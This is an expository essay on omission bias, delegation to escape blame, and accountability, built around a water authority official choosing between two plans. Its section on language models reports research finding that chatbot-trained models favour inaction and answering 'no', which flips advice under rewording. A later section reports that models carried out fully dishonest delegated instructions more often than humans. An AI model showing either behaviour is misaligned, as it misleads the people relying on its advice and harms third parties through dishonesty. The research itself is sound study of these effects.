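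Some evidence also comes from real vaccination decisions. Asch, Baron and colleagues (*Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, 1994) mailed a survey to 200 subscribers of a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. Mothers who showed omission bias were more likely to resist the vaccine. However, readers of such a magazine may be unusual, and mothers' existing distrust of the vaccine may have shaped their answers to the survey's imaginary problem.

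### Harm by speaking and harm by staying silent

Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Jonathan Baron published experiments in 1991 that didn't involve probabilities. In one story, John is due to play a tennis final against Ivan Lendl, a much better player who is allergic to cayenne pepper. At dinner the night before, John plans to recommend a salad dressing that contains it. In one ending, John recommends the dressing. In the other, Ivan orders it before John can speak, and John says nothing.

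Ten of the 33 participants thought John behaved worse when he recommended the dressing than when he kept quiet, and none thought the reverse. The other 23 saw no difference. This is clear evidence of a tendency to judge action more harshly than inaction, but most participants did not show it.

Each participant in that experiment compared both endings, which may have suggested to them that the difference ought to matter. Jamison and colleagues therefore showed each of their 313 participants only one ending. They used the tennis story and another about a witness who either lies to the police or fails to come forward. Participants still judged harmful actions more harshly than harmful omissions, by 0.45 to 0.47 standard deviations for immorality and 0.40 to 0.53 for responsibility. A gap of 0.45 means that if someone who read about the action were paired at random with someone who read about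 the omission, the first would give the harsher rating about 62% of the time.

The meta-analysis *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), by Siu Kit Yeung, Tijen Yay and Gilad Feldman, combined 49 effects from 21 samples. The average gap was again 0.45 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.14 to 0.77. Some tests for publication bias suggested that journals had favored positive results, so the true average may be lower. The effect was also stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions. An official may therefore be right to expect harsher blame for harmful action than for harmful inaction, even if their own preference for inaction is weaker than the tennis story suggests.

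### When does acting bring more regret?

Anticipated regret could explain why people prefer inaction even when no moral judgment is involved. When a choice turns out badly, people compare the result with what might have been. Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller proposed that people can more easily imagine not doing something they did than doing something they didn't do. A bad result therefore seems more avoidable, and hurts more, when it follows an action.

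In one of their 1994 experiments, Baron and Ritov asked 62 students to compare two investors who had each earned 6,000 shekels but could have earned 10,000. One had switched companies, and the other had considered switching but stayed. Sixty-eight percent of the students thought the investor who stayed would feel better, and 31% chose the one who switched. But when 6,000 shekels was the better of the two possible results, 58% thought the investor who switched would feel better.

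Acting seems to intensify both disappointment and pleasure. Fear of regret will therefore keep people from acting mainly when they worry about a bad result more than they look forward to a good one.

Regret also depends on what people will find out. In *Outcome Knowledge, Regret, and Omission Bias* (1995), Ritov and Baron found that participants tolerated less risk from a vaccine when the decision maker would learn the outcome. But participants did not always favor inaction. They thought it better to change a production process than to leave it alone, until they learned that leaving it alone would have produced a better result.

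The effect can reverse after a bad experience. In 2002 Marcel Zeelenberg and colleagues asked people about soccer coaches whose teams lost a match. If the team had also lost its previous match, participants expected a coach who had kept the same players to feel more regret than one who had changed them. The earlier loss gave the coach a reason to act, so doing nothing became harder to justify. An official whose pumps keep failing has a similar reason to act.

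Jamison and colleagues also found a reversal, with participants expecting slightly more regret after harmful omissions than after harmful actions. But the characters in those stories meant to do harm, and participants expected less regret from people who seemed to act more deliberately. They may have assumed that a man who talks a rival into eating something harmful won't be sorry afterward. Participants still judged the actions to be worse even though they expected less regret from them, so omission bias in moral judgment does not depend on regret.

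### A new drug that would harm some patients

An approver also has to consider how others will react. In *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims*, Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger (1994) had participants judge whether a drug was acceptable for the American market. They varied whether participants felt accountable for their decisions, whether the drug was already on the market, and the drug's risks and benefits.

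Participants accepted the drug more readily when its benefits were larger and its side effects less likely, as the value-based account predicts. But they tolerated less risk from a drug that patients could not yet buy, and feeling accountable made them more cautious too. When a new drug carried moderate or high risk, accountable participants were also especially likely to postpone the decision or pass it to someone else, even though the drug would save many more lives than it took.

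These participants avoided the decision, but they were more likely to recognize several sides of the problem and connect them, so a lack of thought does not explain their avoidance. Careful thought may have made the drawbacks of both decisions more vivid.

Tetlock and Boettger explain the results by two processes that strengthen each other. People weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, and they want to avoid being blamed by identifiable people whom a change would hurt. Suppose a new drug would save 100 people and kill 10. If a regulator approves it, 10 families can blame the drug. If the regulator rejects it, 100 people die of their disease, and few of their families will connect the death with the decision.

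The US Food and Drug Administration shows a similar pattern. According to Edgar and Rothman's *New Rules for New Drugs*, the agency defined its goal after 1962 as minimizing risk and left others to worry about curing disease. It had a strong incentive to avoid approving a harmful drug, even if that meant making the larger error of keeping out an effective one. This account concerns the agency's mandate as well as its fear of blame, so it does not show that individual officials knowingly made worse choices to protect themselves.

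### When is it reasonable to treat acts and omissions differently?

Baron and Ritov call the preference for omissions a bias because it keeps people from achieving their own goals. But some people have a goal of not harming anyone themselves. Most people think a surgeon must not kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. A surgeon can refuse while understanding that more people will die as a result. On a common moral view, the healthy patient has a right not to be killed, and the other five have no right to be saved that way.

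The law also often distinguishes between causing harm and failing to prevent it. Baron and Ritov point out that many countries have no law against failing to rescue someone. They also criticize American law for holding drug companies liable for harm from well-made compulsory vaccines, but not for harm caused by failing to produce vaccines. One practical argument for the distinction is that everyone can obey a duty not to cause harm, while a duty to prevent every harm would have no obvious limit. Courts can also trace an injury more easily to the person who caused it than to one of the many people who might have prevented it.

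Caution about acting can make sense even for someone who cares only about results. Participants in experiments know the exact risks, while a real official has estimates that may be wrong. The official can examine the current schedule's record but has only a forecast for a new plan. If the new plan would also be hard to undo, the case against it should include more than its stated risk.

These arguments do not apply equally to every example. In the vaccination problem, the same child faces both risks and the parent is responsible for protecting that child from both, so accepting the larger risk is hard to defend. A regulator has more reason to hesitate over a new drug because it may kill patients who would otherwise have lived, although patients who know the risk could decide to accept it. Tetlock and Boettger point out more generally that a choice can look irrational in one ethical or political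 framework and quite reasonable in another.

The water authority official's job is to maintain the system, so the official is responsible for keeping the current schedule as well as for changing it. The official could reasonably reject Plan A because they distrust the 2% estimate. But if the estimate is sound, the people who pay for the current schedule don't benefit from its requiring no signature.

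### Do language models also favor inaction?

If AI systems evaluate plans as well as propose them, any tendency to favor inaction will affect the advice that approvers receive. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared language models with people in four studies. The first gave 285 people and four models 13 moral dilemmas, including whether to report unethical practices at work. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) lists the models as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct. The models' answers usually favored inaction, and did so more often than people's answers.

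A second study with 474 people reworded the dilemmas. Most of the models also tended to answer "no," but people did not. Rewording a question so that "no" meant the opposite could therefore reverse a model's advice. Both tendencies appeared again in a third study, which used everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

The fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the cause. The version that its developer had trained as a chatbot showed both tendencies. The original version, before that training, did not show them, and neither did a version that other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments. This suggests that chatbot training produced the tendencies, at least in this family of models.

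Tests of newer models have found a weaker preference for inaction. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses two versions of each of 218 dilemmas. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, which is badly injured and suffering. In the first version, a friend will kill the deer painlessly if the driver says so. In the second, the friend will kill it unless the driver objects. A model whose advice aims to end the deer's suffering should tell the driver to speak up in the first version and stay silent in the second. A model that recommends silence in both has chosen inaction whatever happens to the deer.

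| Model | Inaction in both versions | Action in both versions | Same outcome in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22.0% | 1.8% | 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

The models usually favored the same outcome in both versions, and two of them chose action in both versions more often than they chose inaction in both. Eight other models, many of them smaller or older, chose inaction in both versions between 6% and 55% of the time. In each of the three model families where Lee and colleagues compared two sizes, the larger model chose inaction less often.

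These figures probably overstate how often the models would favor inaction in general. Lee and colleagues selected dilemmas on which different moral theories disagreed. When they drew dilemmas at random from the full set, the average for the five models in the table fell from 16.6% to 7.5%. Inaction was also always the "no" answer, so a model that tended to answer "no" would appear to favor inaction. Choosing inaction twice is not always a mistake either, since someone might believe that the driver should not interfere either way.

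The way models are asked to answer also affects how often they favor inaction. Across the eight other models, 30% of answers favored inaction in both versions when the models had to answer immediately. This fell to 14% when they reasoned step by step first, and to 21% when they first stated a general moral principle. It rose to 40% when they gave a tentative answer and then argued against it, perhaps because committing to an answer early led them to defend it. Reasoning first and stating a principle first both made the models more consistent, but also roughly doubled the share of cases where they chose action in both versions.

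Other research also suggests that a result for one model and one form of question may not hold for another. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (2025), GPT-4o advised diverting a runaway trolley to save more people in 41.5% of 1,000 attempts, while o1-mini, a model designed to reason before answering, did so in 99.2%. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that just relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers.

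None of these experiments tested maintenance plans, and as Maier told Dolan, the 2025 study did not measure whether people follow the models' advice. But the same problem could easily arise at the water authority. An AI evaluator might answer "no" when the official asks whether to start Plan A, and also "no" when the official asks whether to stop it. The first answer would keep the current schedule and the second would let Plan A go ahead, even though the plan is the same. The official can check for this by asking both questions separately and seeing whether the answers lead to the same outcome.

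## Do people hand hard choices to others to escape responsibility?

An official who doesn't want to choose between Plan A and Plan B can also pass the decision to someone else, as some accountable participants did in Tetlock and Boettger's drug experiment. Unlike postponing, delegating means that someone else makes the decision. Several experiments suggest that people often delegate to escape responsibility, and that delegating to a human colleague achieves this better than delegating to a machine.

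### Choosing for other people

In 2016 the marketing researcher Mary Steffel and her colleagues Elanor Williams and Jaclyn Perrmann-Graham published experiments in which people could make or delegate choices about hotels, meals and business. People delegated more when choosing for someone else than for themselves, especially if the choice could turn out badly. According to Northeastern University's *New research explores why people 'pass the buck'*, they were two or three times as likely to delegate an unappealing choice if it was for someone else.

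The researchers concluded that people delegated choices for others to avoid feeling responsible and being blamed, rather than because they cared less about other people's results or found choosing for others harder. Choosing for someone else did not have the same effect on whether people delayed the decision or flipped a coin, neither of which gives the responsibility to anyone else. People also delegated only to those who could take on the responsibility, whether or not they had any expertise. Someone who only wanted a better decision would have looked for an expert.

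Even without an audience, people may delegate to avoid blaming themselves. In *Delegating Decisions*, Steffel and Williams report eight experiments in which consumers delegated difficult choices, again regardless of the other person's expertise. They distinguish disappointment with a result from regret about one's own decision. A diner who lets a friend order may still get a bad meal but won't regret having chosen it. Expecting either disappointment or regret contributed to delegation, but only expected regret led to it directly.

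### A game in which punishment moves

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested whether delegating protects people from blame. Students in Zurich played in groups of four for real money. The first player could divide 20 points equally, with 5 for each player, or unfairly, with 9 each for the first and second players and 1 each for the two receivers. The first player could also let the second player choose between these divisions. One of the receivers could then spend a point to take up to seven points from the other players.

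The table shows the average number of points that receivers took away.

| What happened | Taken from the first player | Taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| First player chose the unfair division | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| First player delegated, and second player chose the unfair division | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| First player delegated, and second player chose the fair division | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| First player chose the fair division | 0.19 | 0.15 |

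When the first player delegated and the second player made the unfair choice, receivers' punishment took about 70% fewer points from the first player than when the first player made that choice directly. First players seem to have expected this, since only 17% delegated in a version without punishment, compared with 56% when receivers could punish. Delegating also earned first players more points, an average of 5.93, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair division and 4.73 for the unfair one. When other students played ten rounds, receivers did not start punishing delegators more, and delegation rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

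Receivers may have had good reason to blame the second player more than the first player who delegated. Bartling and Fischbacher measure responsibility by how much each player's action raised the chance of the unfair division. Of the 36 first players who could delegate and faced punishment, six chose the unfair division and 20 delegated. Eight of those 20 second players then chose it, so the chance was 39% overall (14 in 36) and 40% after delegation (8 in 20). Delegating therefore raised the chance by only about one percentage point, while the second player's choice raised it from 40% to 100%. By this measure, the first player was only about 2% responsible. If receivers knew these figures, they were rather harsh on delegators, since about a quarter of the points they took from the two players came from the first. They may have blamed the first player for not choosing the fair division, which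 would have ruled out the unfair one.

The pressure to choose acceptably also seems to have shifted to the second player. When punishment was possible, 12 of the 20 second players who received the decision chose the fair division. Without it, only one of six did, though six people are too few for a firm conclusion.

Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that shifting blame is one reason firms hire outside advisers. But their game is about greed, and everyone could see which division was unfair. Plans A and B present a hard tradeoff, and people might disagree about whether the official or a colleague had done anything wrong.

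### Can a machine take the blame?

In another version of the game, the first player could delegate to a computerized die that had a 40% chance of choosing the unfair division. When it did, receivers took 2.98 points from the first player, compared with 4.64 when the first player chose that division directly. Delegating to the die reduced the punishment by about a third, far less than delegating to a person did.

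Unlike a die, an AI system can give reasons for its choice. But nobody can fine or dismiss it, so it may be poorly suited to taking the blame. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, asked about 1,800 people to imagine a bank employee who handled loans with either an AI system or a human colleague. The pair had made an error, such as discriminating against applicants, but nothing showed which of them had caused it. Participants divided responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher numbers meant more responsibility for the employee. In some studies, they imagined being that employee.

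| Study | Employee being judged | Score with an AI partner | Score with a human partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The participant | 48 | 41 |
| 2, serious error | Someone else | 65 | 51 |
| 2, minor error | Someone else | 65 | 54 |
| 3 | The participant | 59 | 48 |
| 4 | The participant | 56 | 45 |
| 4 | Someone else | 64 | 55 |

People consistently gave the employee more responsibility when the partner was an AI system than when it was a human colleague, even when this meant accepting more responsibility themselves. The AI system still received between about a third and a half of the responsibility. In the second study, people also judged the AI system to have less autonomy than a human colleague, which statistically accounted for a little under half of the difference in responsibility. Although the studies were not preregistered and participants only imagined the errors, with no jobs at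 stake, the effect appeared in all four studies.

Another experiment also found that people blamed the human more than the AI system. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) compares low and medium levels of AI agency and reports average blame ratings of 87 and 94 for the human, and 57 and 26 for the AI system. The AI system's rating differed by about 31 points between the two levels and the human's by only about 7, so it seems people can blame an AI system more without blaming the human much less.

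### A drone overseer with one option

These studies leave open how people feel when an AI system restricts what they can do. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone on ten flights. When something went wrong, such as bad weather, participants saw six possible actions and had seven seconds to select one or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI system left all six actions available or blocked all but four, two or one.

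On the first nine flights, the right action was always available. On the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced a failure. Participants then rated how strongly they agreed that they were responsible for the crash.

People with one available action felt less responsible for the drone crash than people with two, four or six. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among those three groups. People with one action also felt that they had less influence over the crash and understood it less well, but they did not hold the drone's developer significantly more responsible than the others did.

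Accuracy followed the same pattern, improving only when one action was left. That improvement reflected the AI system's accuracy rather than the overseers', because they could only accept or reject the right answer. Cutting the number of actions from six to two did not detectably improve accuracy, although it should have helped anyone who was guessing. The AI system removed the least suitable actions first, and the overseers may already have been able to rule those out.

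People took less responsibility in one experiment and more in the other, but the experiments tested different things. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI partner with a human one and left it unclear who had done what, while Faas and colleagues always used an AI system and varied how freely the human could choose. Both results fit the idea that people assign responsibility to whoever seems to have been free to act differently. That is usually the human when the partner is an AI system, unless the system has left the human nothing to choose.

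On the tenth flight, people who could choose among several actions felt responsible for a crash that none of those actions could have prevented. A system could therefore keep an official feeling responsible by adding a second plan that is no real alternative. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such "pseudo-choices." Being able to reject every option may not be enough either. Participants did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because it would not have saved the drone.

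The experiment is a limited guide to real oversight. No actual drone could crash, the participants were not trained overseers, and the AI system never blocked the right action on the first nine flights. We don't know how people would have felt if the system had left them only a bad option when a good one existed.

### Feeling responsible and getting the blame

People can feel less responsible for a decision without being blamed less for it by others. An official who was given one plan and ten minutes to sign it may feel like a bystander when it fails, but outsiders see the signature and may not know how little time the official had.

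Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone." A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In Elish's account, the human closest to an automated system can similarly take the blame when it fails, despite having had little control over it, which protects the technology and its makers. Faas and colleagues also warn that overseers may become scapegoats.

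The experiments make this plausible but don't test it directly. Faas and colleagues asked overseers about their own responsibility, but did not ask outsiders to judge an overseer who had only one option. Nyilasy and colleagues did ask outsiders, but about errors whose cause was unclear. Outsiders might be more lenient if they knew that the overseer had no choice.

Feeling less responsible may still lead people to check work less carefully. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* describes an experiment led by Emma Wiles in which managers reviewed documents containing deliberate errors. The researchers told some managers that an AI tool had produced the documents and others that an "AI employee" had. On average, the label made no detectable difference. But among managers whose organizations already listed AI agents on their org charts, the "AI employee" label led them to assign themselves less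 accountability and catch about 16% fewer errors. This subgroup included only about a quarter of the managers, so the result needs to be replicated.

### Getting a result without asking how

People can also keep their distance from a decision by giving vague instructions. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which people were paid according to the die rolls they reported, from 1 cent for a one to 6 cents for a six. Only the participant saw the roll, so lying was easy. In the first study, 597 people either reported ten rolls themselves or delegated the reports to a machine. Those who delegated specified what the machine should report for each number, trained it with examples, or gave it a general goal.

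People sought more cheating when they could delegate without explicitly asking for it. Someone who sets a goal of high earnings can get a false report without giving an instruction that is plainly a request to lie, such as "Report a six when I roll a two." This pattern held whether people chose to delegate or had to.

In later experiments, people wrote instructions for large language models or for human agents. They did not always ask the models to cheat more than they asked of human agents, but the models were far more likely to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Specific prohibitions reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it. Newer models may behave differently, but people who delegate to a compliant machine lose the check provided by a subordinate who might refuse.

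These experiments concern cheating for small sums, where the honest answer is obvious. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) studied a choice in which profit and fairness conflict. The 2,512 participants acted as loan officers for a US lender and considered pairs of unemployed borrowers who wanted real loans of $10,000. An AI system put one borrower's risk of default below 10% and the other's above 90% (Rand, 2026, *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*). Participants could look at these predictions and, in many conditions, at an explanation of them.

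Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* found that about 80% of participants chose to see the predictions, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation. Participants whose bonuses depended on repayment were more interested in the predictions and less interested in the explanations. In a condition that emphasized checking for fairness, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than participants with a fixed bonus. This gap almost vanished when arbitrary details replaced the demographic ones, so people were not just avoiding extra reading.

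Participants had a financial reason to avoid the explanation of the AI system's recommendation. Those who learned that the system had penalized non-White or female borrowers were more likely to override the recommendation, which put their bonus at risk. Without the explanation, participants could follow the recommendation and not know whether it was discriminatory.

However, some people skip explanations because they don't see how useful an explanation would be. In Chan's second experiment, participants said what they would pay to learn whether a gap in employment had caused a borrower's "high risk" label. They then learned that the borrower had spent the gap studying full-time for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, since a label based on the gap would now deserve less trust, but the amount participants would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when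 Chan guided them through the reasoning.

Choosing not to know may ease a person's conscience without protecting their reputation. According to Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the paper, other participants could penalize loan officers who accepted biased recommendations. The penalties were 51% higher for officers who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender affected the rating. An official who approves Plan A without opening its risk analysis might likewise feel less responsible for a shutdown but be judged more harshly for it.

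### When is it sensible to delegate?

Bartling and Fischbacher designed their game to exclude the usual good reasons for delegating, such as the other person having more knowledge, skill or time. Blunden and Steffel (2024), in *How to Delegate Decision-Making Strategically*, add that delegation can give employees experience and control, but handing over responsibility can damage the relationship.

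Suppose an engineer at the water authority already knows whether the equipment is worn. Using that knowledge raises the expected value of the decision from 8 million to 8.25 million, as the inspection did, but without the delay. The official could let the engineer decide, or ask about the equipment and then decide. Asking is usually better here, because the engineer has no special knowledge of how to weigh an interruption against money. The official could properly refer that question to the authority's board, which is responsible for the public's interests. Delegating the whole decision makes more sense when time is short or the engineer's knowledge is hard to put into words.

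Passing the decision to a colleague who knows no more than the official has no such benefit. The colleague now fears blame for a shutdown and may choose Plan B, at an expected cost of 2 million. A useful test is whether the official would still delegate if everyone would hold the official responsible for the result anyway. An official who wants the engineer's knowledge would, but one who only wants to avoid blame would not.

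Delegating to a rule or a lottery can be sensible when several people have equally good claims. If repairs must cut off the water in one of two similar districts, a coin toss gives both the same chance and prevents favoritism. The official is still responsible for choosing to toss the coin and should announce the method before knowing who will lose. A coin toss would be a poor way to choose between Plan A and Plan B, because it would pick each plan half the time and yield an average of 7 million, 1 million less than approving Plan A.

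## Does having to justify a decision make it better?

An official who can't delegate the choice between Plan A and Plan B may still have to explain it to the authority's board. Organizations often require such explanations in the hope of improving decisions. Psychologists use "accountability" to mean the expectation of having to explain a decision to people who can reward or punish the decision-maker. It leads some people to examine their reasoning, but it leads others to tell their audience what it wants to hear or to defend a choice they have already made. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has studied the subject since the 1980s, told Beck (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment.

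### What kind of audience makes people think harder?

Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and concluded that people think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain it to an audience whose views they don't know. They must also see that audience as well informed, interested in accuracy and entitled to ask for their reasons.

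Timing matters because people who have not taken a position can change their minds without embarrassment. Once the official has told the board that Plan B is best, accepting a good argument for Plan A would be embarrassing, so the official will probably put more effort into rebutting it than considering it.

If the official knows that the board's chair prefers Plan B, the easiest way to avoid trouble is to agree. An official who does not know what the board thinks has to prepare for objections to either plan. One member might ask why the authority risked a shutdown, and another why it gave up 3 million. Tetlock calls this preparation "preemptive self-criticism."

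An uninformed board may accept "Plan B is safer" without asking how much safer, so the official has no need to find out. The audience must also care about accuracy, because people supply whatever their audience rewards. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of forecasters whose audience rewards humor, who would write funnier explanations but make no better forecasts.

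People who think that their audience has no right to question them, or that the audience considers them incompetent, may resent having to justify a decision and do only what is required. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, point out that changing a word or two can turn a polite request for an explanation into an order.

Public officials often answer to people who are not well informed. Gersen and Stephenson (2023) argue in *Over-Accountability* that such an audience can reward bad decisions, and that accountability then makes decisions worse. For example, customers who notice shutdowns but not lost benefits could push the official toward Plan B.

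### Explaining an opinion to a stranger

In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) tested how much timing and the audience's views matter. They asked 325 people about affirmative action, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. They promised one group confidentiality, while everyone else expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. Some of those expecting the conversation knew nothing about the other person's views, and others had heard that the person was consistently liberal or conservative.

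Half the participants wrote down their thoughts on each issue before rating the policies, and the other half rated the policies first. The researchers scored the written thoughts for complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. Someone who considered only one side of an issue scored 1, and someone who saw two sides without connecting them scored 3. Opinions were also measured from 1 to 7, with higher numbers meaning more liberal views.

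| Audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, ratings first | Opinion, thoughts first | Opinion, ratings first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

Expecting to justify their policy ratings clearly made people's thoughts more complex only when they wrote the thoughts down before rating and did not know the audience's views. People who wrote first but knew the audience's views moved their opinions toward those views. People who had already rated the policies wrote simpler thoughts if they expected to justify their ratings than if they didn't, apparently because they were collecting arguments for their own side.

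Some people who shifted toward their audience's views may have partly persuaded themselves while trying to imagine how the audience saw the issue, rather than simply offering flattery. The shift appeared only among people who had time to think before answering, and the thoughts they wrote down accounted for part of it.

The gain in complexity was modest, since an average of 2.05 is still below the score for recognizing two sides of an issue. The issues had no right answers, so the experiment could not show whether more complex thinking led to better judgments. In Tetlock and Boettger's drug experiment, however, accountable people saw more sides of the problem but were more likely to avoid deciding.

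### When the mistake is easy to defend

Other experiments used tasks in which researchers could identify mistakes. In one by Tetlock, published in 1983, people read evidence from a criminal case and judged whether the defendant was guilty. Ordinarily, the evidence they read first influenced them most, even though the order had no bearing on guilt. This bias disappeared among people who knew before reading that they would have to justify their verdict, but remained among those who found out only after reading.

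Simonson and Nye reported in 1992 that people who expected to justify their decisions were less influenced by money they had already spent and could not recover. According to *How does accountability reduce self-enhancement?*, people who expect to defend their opinions of themselves also give less flattering ones, because they pay more attention to their weaknesses.

In these cases, people could correct the mistake by thinking more carefully, and the mistake would have been awkward to defend. Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability tends to strengthen a bias when the biased choice also seems the easiest to justify. The attraction effect is an example. Patil and colleagues cite a 2006 study in which people who had to justify how they made their choices became more susceptible to decoys, as did students in Simonson's 1989 experiment who expected their classmates to evaluate them. Someone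 who thinks harder may notice that the target beats the decoy without realizing that this is irrelevant.

*Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) notes that accountable people may also give weight to details that have little bearing on the question. One possible reason is that mentioning a detail makes them look thorough rather than careless. An official might therefore feel obliged to discuss every item in an AI system's forty-page plan, and might let several minor drawbacks outweigh a major benefit.

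Pressure from an audience can affect experienced professionals too. *Do the Right Thing* studied account managers, researchers and creative staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasize information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. Unlike participants who expect to meet a stranger, people in an established job usually have a good idea of what their audience wants to hear.

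### Answering for the process or the outcome

Process accountability requires people to explain how they reached a decision, whatever its result. Outcome accountability makes them answer only for the result, and a hybrid system covers both. At the water authority, a board that cared about process would ask whether the official had checked the 2% estimate and compared the plans' expected values, while one that cared about outcomes would ask how much money the plan had brought in and whether the water had stayed on.

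The main argument for process accountability is that people cannot control luck. Plan A causes a shutdown 2% of the time even if the official was right to approve it. Judging the official by that shutdown would be unfair, and fear of being judged that way could push the official toward Plan B. The main argument against it is that people may follow a poor procedure because nobody can blame them for following it, and may put more effort into looking rigorous than into understanding the problem.

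People held accountable for outcomes are free to abandon a poor procedure, but they may also manipulate the results. Tetlock and Mellers describe division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year. The managers produced steady growth by changing the timing of shipments and prepaying for services, which hurt the company as a whole.

In laboratory experiments, people have generally made better decisions when they had to justify how they decided (process accountability) than when they had to answer for the result (outcome accountability). In a well-known 1992 experiment, Simonson and Barry Staw had participants choose one of two products to receive extra money, then told them that the one they chose had done badly. Participants then divided more money between the two products. Those who had to justify how they decided put less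 into the failing product, while those who had to answer for the result tended to put in more.

This finding now looks doubtful. Other researchers repeated the study as closely as possible, and neither kind of accountability had any effect. They tried again with more participants and a stronger form of accountability, and still found no effect. There is somewhat better evidence that people stick with failing decisions when they feel responsible for them. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for Staw's 1976 experiment.

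Other evidence for process accountability is mixed. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which it improved judgments when people could reach the right answer by adding up separate pieces of information, but not when the meaning of one piece depended on the others. However, *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* describes two experiments, one with each type of task, in which having to justify a judgment made people less confident but did not change their accuracy.

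A 2009 study also reported that accountability made people less loss averse, meaning less inclined to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse?* (Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt, 2023) found no such effect in its first two experiments, whether people were accountable for how they decided or for the outcome.

### Ten months of forecasting

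Chang and colleagues compared the systems over a much longer period and in a more realistic task. From August 2014 to June 2015, 1,850 people estimated the chances of world events in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. One question was whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 1, 2015. Participants could answer up to 137 questions and revise each forecast until its question closed.

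After a 90-minute training course, the researchers randomly assigned participants to process, outcome or hybrid accountability. They also assigned some to work alone and others to work in teams, but this did not significantly change the effects of accountability.

The outcome group was accountable only for accuracy and received scores as questions closed, about three times a month. The process group received a monthly score from 0 to 100. Half of it was based on behavior that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as revising forecasts often and opening news stories. The other half came from other trained forecasters' ratings of participants' written explanations. The hybrid group received accuracy and process scores, weighted equally.

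The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the outcomes (1 for what happened, 0 for what didn't). Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 75% chance of happening, and so a 25% chance of not happening. If it happens, the score is (0.75 − 1)² + (0.25 − 0)² = 0.125. If it doesn't, the score is (0.75 − 0)² + (0.25 − 1)² = 1.125. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst scores 2, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.5.

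The table shows how accurate each group's averaged forecasts were, including those of a control group that was not accountable for anything.

| Type of accountability | Brier score of the group's average forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 0.41 |
| Process | 0.33 |
| Hybrid | 0.30 |
| Outcome | 0.28 |

The outcome group beat the process group by 0.23 standard deviations, and the hybrid group beat it by 0.15. The gap between outcome accountability and no accountability was 0.49, but this comparison is much less reliable because the researchers recruited the control group separately, with fewer entry requirements, and did not give its members training or feedback. The differences in recruitment and feedback might explain the gap, but the lack of training probably does not, because untrained people who were accountable for outcomes scored 0.27.

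The comparison among the three accountable groups is stronger because participants were randomly assigned to them, but the scores in the table are for the combined judgment of about 600 people. Individual forecasters in the process group were only slightly less accurate than those in the outcome group, and the two groups did not differ significantly on a second measure of accuracy. Individuals in the hybrid and outcome groups did about equally well. A single official approving a plan may therefore gain much less from outcome accountability than the table suggests.

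Individual forecasters held accountable for process and those held accountable for outcomes were about equally accurate on the tournament's early questions, but the outcome group did better on later ones. The gap between the groups' average forecasts also widened between the opening and closing of each question. Chang and colleagues take this as evidence that people accountable for outcomes were better at learning which strategies worked.

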